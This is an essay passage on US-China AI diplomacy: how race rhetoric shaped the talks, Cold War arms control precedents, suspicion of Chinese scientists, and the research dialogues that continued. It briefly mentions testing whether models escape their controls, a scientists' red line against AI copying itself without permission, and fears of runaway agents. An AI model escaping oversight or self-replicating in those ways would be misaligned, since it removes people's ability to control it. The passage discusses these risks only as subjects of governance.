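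But a president who talks because he feels ahead may stop when he feels threatened. Shortly before the summit, Trump told CBS News that he could accept guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). He also said that China had no guardrails apart from Xi's wishes, but Beijing has complex rules on how companies may use AI, and some Chinese developers are limiting their models' hacking abilities. Someone who doesn't know this will underestimate what China could bring to a negotiation.

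A weaker version of the critics' claim is that the race framing delayed the talks and limited their results. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the September 2026 dialogue. But that period included a change of president and a trade war in which American tariffs on Chinese goods rose above 100 percent, and either could have delayed a second meeting by itself. The two governments also acted fairly quickly after the break-in at Hugging Face, announcing the incident channel less than three months later.

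The vagueness has other possible causes. Neither army wants to reveal how it uses AI, and Biden's agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons was just as short and included no way to check compliance. China also tends to cut off contact to show displeasure. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The new channel could fail in the same way, even if Americans talked about AI politely.

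The framing has probably had more effect on what the two governments are willing to discuss. Human approval of military operations, warnings about incidents and the exchange of testing methods would hardly change which country has the better models. A slowdown might, and Trump has rejected one, citing China. Chan thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If so, the race framing still allows cooperation on accidents and crises but hinders an agreement on the speed of development, which people who fear superintelligence want most.

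### How the Cold War rivals reached agreement

American and Soviet leaders said far worse things about each other than American and Chinese leaders say now, but they still signed a series of arms control agreements. In a 2024 joint statement, Chinese and Western scientists wrote that scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War had helped avert a thermonuclear catastrophe, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the statement in its collection of expert opinion from both countries.

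During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, while each side wondered whether the other was about to attack. Eight months later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

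The United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer, and the Soviets wouldn't accept as many inspections on their territory as the Americans wanted. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when both countries had satellites that could count launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. By then the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers, whereas a treaty in 1962 would have locked in its inferiority.

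Other forms of cooperation needed neither equality nor inspection. Siddiqui and colleagues cite American and Soviet work on preventing accidental nuclear detonations. American officials, for example, let the Soviets learn about electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. They did so out of self-interest, because a Soviet weapon fired by accident or by a rogue officer could have killed Americans.

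The AI agreements of 2026 mostly resemble these early steps. A crisis line helps both countries even if neither trusts the other, and so does a better method for testing whether a model will escape its controls. A limit on training would be more like the missile treaties, but training involves nothing as easy to count as a launcher. Even the promise to keep people involved in military decisions would be hard to check, because a foreign inspector can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether an officer approved its last strike. China is also behind, as the Soviet Union was in the early 1960s, so a treaty that froze the present balance would have little appeal in Beijing.

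Cold War history gives the critics some support on rhetoric. In June 1963 Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, gave a speech at American University asking Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and the test ban followed within two months. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 but began to speak more gently in January 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Both agreements followed a change of tone, but the tone may have mattered less than what came with it, since Kennedy also used his speech to announce a halt to American tests in the atmosphere, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons.

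### Suspicion of Chinese scientists

Scientists have less protection from suspicion than presidents do, so talk of a race might harm research more than diplomacy. The number of joint papers is ambiguous evidence of such harm. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2023, researchers in the United States and China co-wrote about four times as many AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, and more than any other pair of countries. But the number of joint papers grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. The pandemic had stopped most travel between the two countries by then, and papers take a long time to write, so the slowdown could be due to the pandemic as easily as to politics.

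The China Initiative did more obvious damage. The Justice Department started the program in November 2018 to fight the theft of trade secrets, but it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department ended the program in February 2022, after a review by Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases. Olsen said the program had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

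The sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues surveyed 1,304 American scientists of Chinese descent that winter for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Sixty-five percent were worried about collaborating with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The program covered every field from medicine to farming, and its official purpose was to stop espionage. The survey is evidence of how suspicion affects researchers, but race framing about AI was at most a minor cause of that suspicion.

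Competition over AI and similar technologies had a more direct effect on the 1979 agreement between the United States and China to cooperate on science. The two governments renewed it in December 2024, but only for basic research, and the United States excluded AI and other critical technologies. A government worried only about its military secrets might have excluded them too.

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American writing about an AI arms race draws on older anti-Chinese rhetoric. In the late nineteenth century, "yellow peril" referred to the fear that Asians would overwhelm the West. McInerney finds similar ideas in accounts that treat the United States and China as opposing civilizations. If she is right, talk of a race with China may cast suspicion on Chinese people everywhere, including those who work in American laboratories.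 But she analyzes texts and doesn't measure whether readers then refused to hire or work with Chinese people.

Suspicion could also hurt the United States in the race. According to figures Wasil and Durgin cite, 26 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China and 28 percent from the United States. Many of the Chinese researchers work for American companies and universities. If they leave because they feel unwelcome, American laboratories will lose people Chinese laboratories would want to hire.

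### The research dialogues that survived

Meetings between experts held up better than official talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of discussions on AI and security since October 2019, through the pandemic and two changes of US president. They have also published a glossary of AI terms for readers in both countries. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading scientists five times since October 2023. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants named five "red lines" that AI should never cross, including copying itself without permission and helping to develop weapons.

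In the China Focus essay, Li argues that these dialogues survived because private foundations paid for them. American and Chinese cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew his support. Li also thinks it helped that the scientists fear the same technical failures and that many of them have known one another for years. He has held research posts at several Chinese institutes, so he has reason to see the work as important. But the meetings have in fact continued, so the race framing has not made contact impossible.

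The influence of these meetings is less certain. Li admits that few of the results reach policymakers, because most of the Americans who attend have little contact with the people who advise Congress on competing with China. The Chinese experts are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreigners unsure whether their opinions are independent. Scientists' meetings during the Cold War had similar limits. The Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons, started in 1957, and the nuclear test ban came six years later, after the Cuban missile crisis had made politicians more receptive.

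Siddiqui and colleagues, including Kristy Loke and Jeffrey Ding, looked for topics the two governments could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and companies' reports on their own models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original and labeled 430 passages by the risk or the method of governing AI each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how closely the American and Chinese passages on each topic agreed, and discussed any differences in their judgments.

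| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in new conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; testers who try to make a model misbehave |
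| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

The group treated the topics with strong or moderate agreement as the most promising. But the two countries can mean quite different things by the same topic. American officials worried that AI could help people build chemical and biological weapons more than the internet already does. A Chinese evaluation listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A draft Chinese safety standard did mention chemical and biological weapons, but a later version omitted the reference.

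The American half of the comparison is also out of date, because much of it came from Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked after the group had finished its analysis. And officials in the two countries can write similar things without wanting to cooperate, especially when they are writing for domestic readers, as they were in the documents the group deliberately chose.

Some of the topics reached the official agenda anyway. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The documents agreed moderately on such evaluations. They agreed strongly on transparency for users, but he did not list it among the subjects. The governments started with runaway agents and military decisions because these had frightened them more.
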